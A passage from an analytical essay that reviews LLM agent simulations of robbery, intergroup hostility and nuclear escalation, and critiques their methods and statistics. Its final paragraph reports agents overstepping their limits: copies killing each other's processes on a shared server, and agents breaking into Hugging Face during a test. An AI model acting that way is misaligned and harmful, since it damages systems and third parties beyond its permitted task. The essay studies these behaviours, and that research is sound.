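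Strong agents have good reason to rob weak ones. A robber loses 1 point of health on every attempt and gains half its own strength score if it succeeds, so an agent with a score of 6 gains 3 points from a success. If its chance against an equal is 50%, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 points per attempt. It can expect to gain 1.7 points against a much weaker victim and lose 0.7 against a much stronger one. The victim may retaliate later, but retaliation isn't automatic.

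Agents can also fight, which lowers the victim's health without raising the attacker's. Suppose the victim has 40 points, the maximum, and each successful blow removes 6. Killing it takes seven successful blows, or about 14 attempts if each has an even chance of success. The victim therefore has about 14 turns to respond to a lone attacker, but only three or four if four attackers act together. Attacking in a group thus reduces each attacker's risk here, much as it does in a chimpanzee raid.

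Killing was rare, however, and when food was scarce the agents seem to have chosen targets by moral type. Zhou and colleagues gave each agent one of four types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents about their families. Reciprocal agents helped those who would help them, and universal agents helped everyone. In the runs with scarce food, selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these would neither help them nor share. Kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively.

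The agents could see each other's moral types, so they knew who was likely to become an enemy. This fits the part of the imbalance-of-power hypothesis that requires hostility. The results don't test the part about strength, because Zhou and colleagues sorted the attacks by moral type and not by the strength of the attacker and victim.

Selfish agents did badly. When food was scarce, they survived to the end in one of four runs, while reciprocal agents survived in three. In four other runs, agents couldn't see each other's types, but the selfish ones soon revealed themselves by behaving aggressively, and none of them survived. An attacker that lost 1 point of health at the time could thus suffer far more harm once others knew about the attack. With only four runs per setting, though, the survival rates are unreliable.

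The prompts also scripted much of the behaviour. They told universal agents never to rob or fight. Every agent had to fill in a long memory form with a section for planning retaliation. Agents were to start planning if a hunter kept a kill for three steps without sharing, and the listed goals included fighting the offender to death. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents were following instructions, and they treat only the question of which type survives as open.

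### Fear of another group

A group may attack because it expects to win easily or because it feels threatened. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied the second motive in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and let them work, talk and move around for three simulated days. Throughout, the program inserted beliefs into what the agents perceived and remembered. Some agents received the belief that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither.

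Material threat raised the rate of hostile acts by 0.33 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.16 for symbolic threat. Adding a symbolic threat to a material one made almost no difference. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour, even though the program kept inserting the threatening beliefs.

If these results carry over to unequal groups, a gap in strength could make the weaker side more hostile, because it has more reason to fear for its safety. But the program assigned the agents' feelings instead of letting them judge the threat from the other group's strength. The experiment therefore shows what agents do once they feel threatened, but it doesn't test whether a stronger neighbour would make them feel that way.

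In further runs, one group had 20 agents and the other had five. The larger group committed more hostile acts in total, especially when the groups lived apart. But 20 agents will usually commit more hostile acts than five, and the difference per agent was not statistically significant.

Two groups can commit the same number of hostile acts per agent but attack at different rates when they meet. Suppose 20 majority agents and five minority agents have 100 meetings, each between one agent from each group, and every agent attacks once. The majority then attacks in 20 of the meetings and the minority in five, because each minority agent has four times as many meetings in which to commit its one attack. Counting acts per meeting would help, but some hostile acts, such as a speech denouncing the other group, don't require a meeting.

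The agents didn't know the overall size of each group, so they couldn't deliberately exploit an advantage in numbers. Hostility in the town also included interruptions and insults, which are far less severe than killing. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral models because the models behind ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the amount of hostility in the town is a poor guide to how those models would behave.

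### Nuclear rivals with opposite advantages

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave two rival states very different forces. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led these states through 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

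Every turn, both leaders choose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores these from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only descriptions. The first use of a nuclear weapon scores 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scores 850. The side that escalates more will generally gain territory, and a large enough lead ends the game.

Every turn, the models also see an estimate of the two sides' strength. In Payne's example, Alpha has 39% of the conventional power and 57% of the nuclear power. The 57% figure makes the nuclear gap look small, although Alpha has more than five times as many warheads.

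GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt emphasises | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies will defect if the leader backs down | 125 to 250 |
| Power transition | None | A rising state challenges a declining one | 175 to 450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The side with more territory takes everything | 450 to 725 |
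| Standoff | 12 turns | Losing the territory would be a major defeat | 850 to 950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Defeat means the end of the state | 725 to 1,000 |
| First-strike fear | 15 turns | The side that strikes first will probably survive | 950 to 1,000 |

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower option and a random accident built into the game raised the level. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, although it typically escalated to about 850 in both kinds.

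The results also depended on the model. In the alliance test, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

Payne concludes that deadlines and the identity of the model drove escalation, and that the balance of forces did not. The first claim is well supported, but every scenario with a deadline also had its own story, and some of those stories included pressure on the leader to act. The regime-survival prompt included a statement that all options must be considered, and the first-strike prompt included a call for decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

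The conclusion about the balance of forces has weaker support. Each game began with much the same balance, so it can't explain why one game escalated further than another, even if it has a large effect. To measure that effect, Payne would have to run the same scenario repeatedly with the same models, making one state stronger each time. Alpha and Beta are also each strong where the other is weak, so neither is clearly the stronger side.

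Payne reports that each model kept its usual style whether it led Alpha or Beta. This is some evidence against a large effect of the balance of forces, but the prompt also describes Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as a risk-taker, which could hide or exaggerate any effect. Combat wears down both sides during a game, so researchers could use the turn-by-turn records to check whether a model escalated more when it was ahead.

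The models mentioned the military balance when they explained their choices, but they used it to justify escalation whether they were weaker or stronger. When Claude played itself, one side called for bold action on the first turn despite its weaker conventional forces. Six turns later, the other side cited its superior nuclear arsenal as a reason to escalate.

Deadlines may have had such a large effect partly because they make attacking less risky. If a state uses nuclear weapons on turn 5, its rival can retaliate on turn 6, but no one can retaliate after the last turn. A state that is losing also has little left to protect. Both reasons apply whichever side has the larger forces, so the deadline results fit the idea that lower risk to the attacker encourages attack, even without a capability gap.

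Threats seldom made opponents yield. After a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only four of 28 cases, and no model in any game chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Bargaining theory would lead us to expect more yielding, but the rules rewarded escalation with territory, and several prompts warned that backing down would be disastrous. State A was always the designated aggressor, so the games can't show whether a model would have started a crisis unprompted.

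### Asking the same question five times

With 21 games, it's hard to tell a model's settled tendencies from luck. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving eight models each of 9,514 prompts five times, with the answers in a different order each time. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advises a state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

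Models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same recommendation in all five answers. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

GPT-5.2, which also played in Payne's games, gave the same answer all five times for only 47% of prompts. With a model this inconsistent on single questions, two games with the same players and scenario could go very differently. Small differences between win rates could easily be due to chance, though large contrasts, such as GPT-5.2's behaviour with and without a deadline, are less likely to be.

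Jensen and colleagues varied which state the model was advising, but not relative strength. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The rate was higher for the weaker powers among these three, but strength alone doesn't explain the full ranking, because India and Israel, whose arsenals are far smaller than Russia's, were close to the United States at the bottom.

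Known policies and reputations may explain more of the models' answers. When the models could suggest answers of their own, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan, by contrast, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A model that draws on such facts may give sensible advice, but its answers then mix the effect of a state's strength with the effect of everything else people have written about that state.

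### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that a state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. This changed how often the models chose nuclear options by at most about 8 percentage points. Instructions can matter more in longer games.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeats an earlier wargame in which eight nations, all run by the same model, choose from 27 actions over 14 days. Escalation scores range from −2 for some peaceful actions to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter tried different instructions and lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is.

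| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 |

The added instructions were under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. The one with the largest effect told the model to think about de-escalation, so the result mostly shows that the model could follow a hint. A 50-word summary of research on escalation, which didn't directly tell the model to do this, lowered the score by only about 8%.

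The effect of temperature probably has a simpler cause. The most violent action scores 60 points and the most peaceful one scores −2, so a few randomly chosen violent actions raise the average a great deal. A model's most likely action could be the same at both settings, and the model could still score much higher at a temperature of 1. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose partly because it had little safety training.

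Quoting a single attack rate for a model is misleading because the rate depends on the prompt's wording. Researchers can still measure the effect of a capability gap if they use the same wording for equal and unequal pairs. Suppose a model attacks equally strong rivals 40% of the time and weaker ones 60%. If a calmer prompt lowered these rates to 10% and 30%, the gap in strength would still add 20 points. But the 20-point difference could also disappear under the calmer prompt, which would mean that the effect depends on the wording, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with several prompts.

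It also needs many more than six trials. An experimenter would need about 97 trials with equal pairs and 97 with unequal ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% by the usual standard of statistical significance.

### Acting out a story or weighing the odds

Language models learn from human writing, including war fiction, survival stories and books on nuclear strategy. A model in a simulated crisis may therefore be continuing a familiar kind of story instead of calculating what it would gain. In Payne's games, Gemini wrote that it intentionally used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, repeating a phrase from the prompt's description of Beta's leader.

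Researchers can test whether a model is weighing the odds or acting out a story by changing the odds and the wording separately. Rewording the scenario while keeping the same rewards and risks should not affect a model that weighs the odds, and changing the odds while keeping the same story should not affect a model that is acting it out.

Some of the experiments cover the first half of this test. GPT-4o appeared to behave differently when the starvation scenario was called a game, though there were very few trials. Replacing one country's name with another tripled the rate of nuclear advice, but a country's name also carries information about its forces and policies. To test capability asymmetry, an experiment must also cover the second half by making an attack progressively safer for one side while leaving the story unchanged, and none of the simulations above does this.

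An agent that attacks because it is playing a role can do as much damage as one that attacks after weighing the risks, but the two should respond differently to a gap in strength. For a model playing a role, the gap should matter mainly when the text draws attention to it, and it might lead the model to spare a weaker rival as easily as to attack. A model that weighs the risks should attack more often as the risk falls, even when the text describes its rival in neutral terms.

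Agents can also attack without being given a story about war or survival. The three copies that killed each other's processes on Anthropic's shared server had an ordinary programming task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because they attacked a company rather than rival agents, the incident isn't evidence about whether agents prefer weaker opponents.
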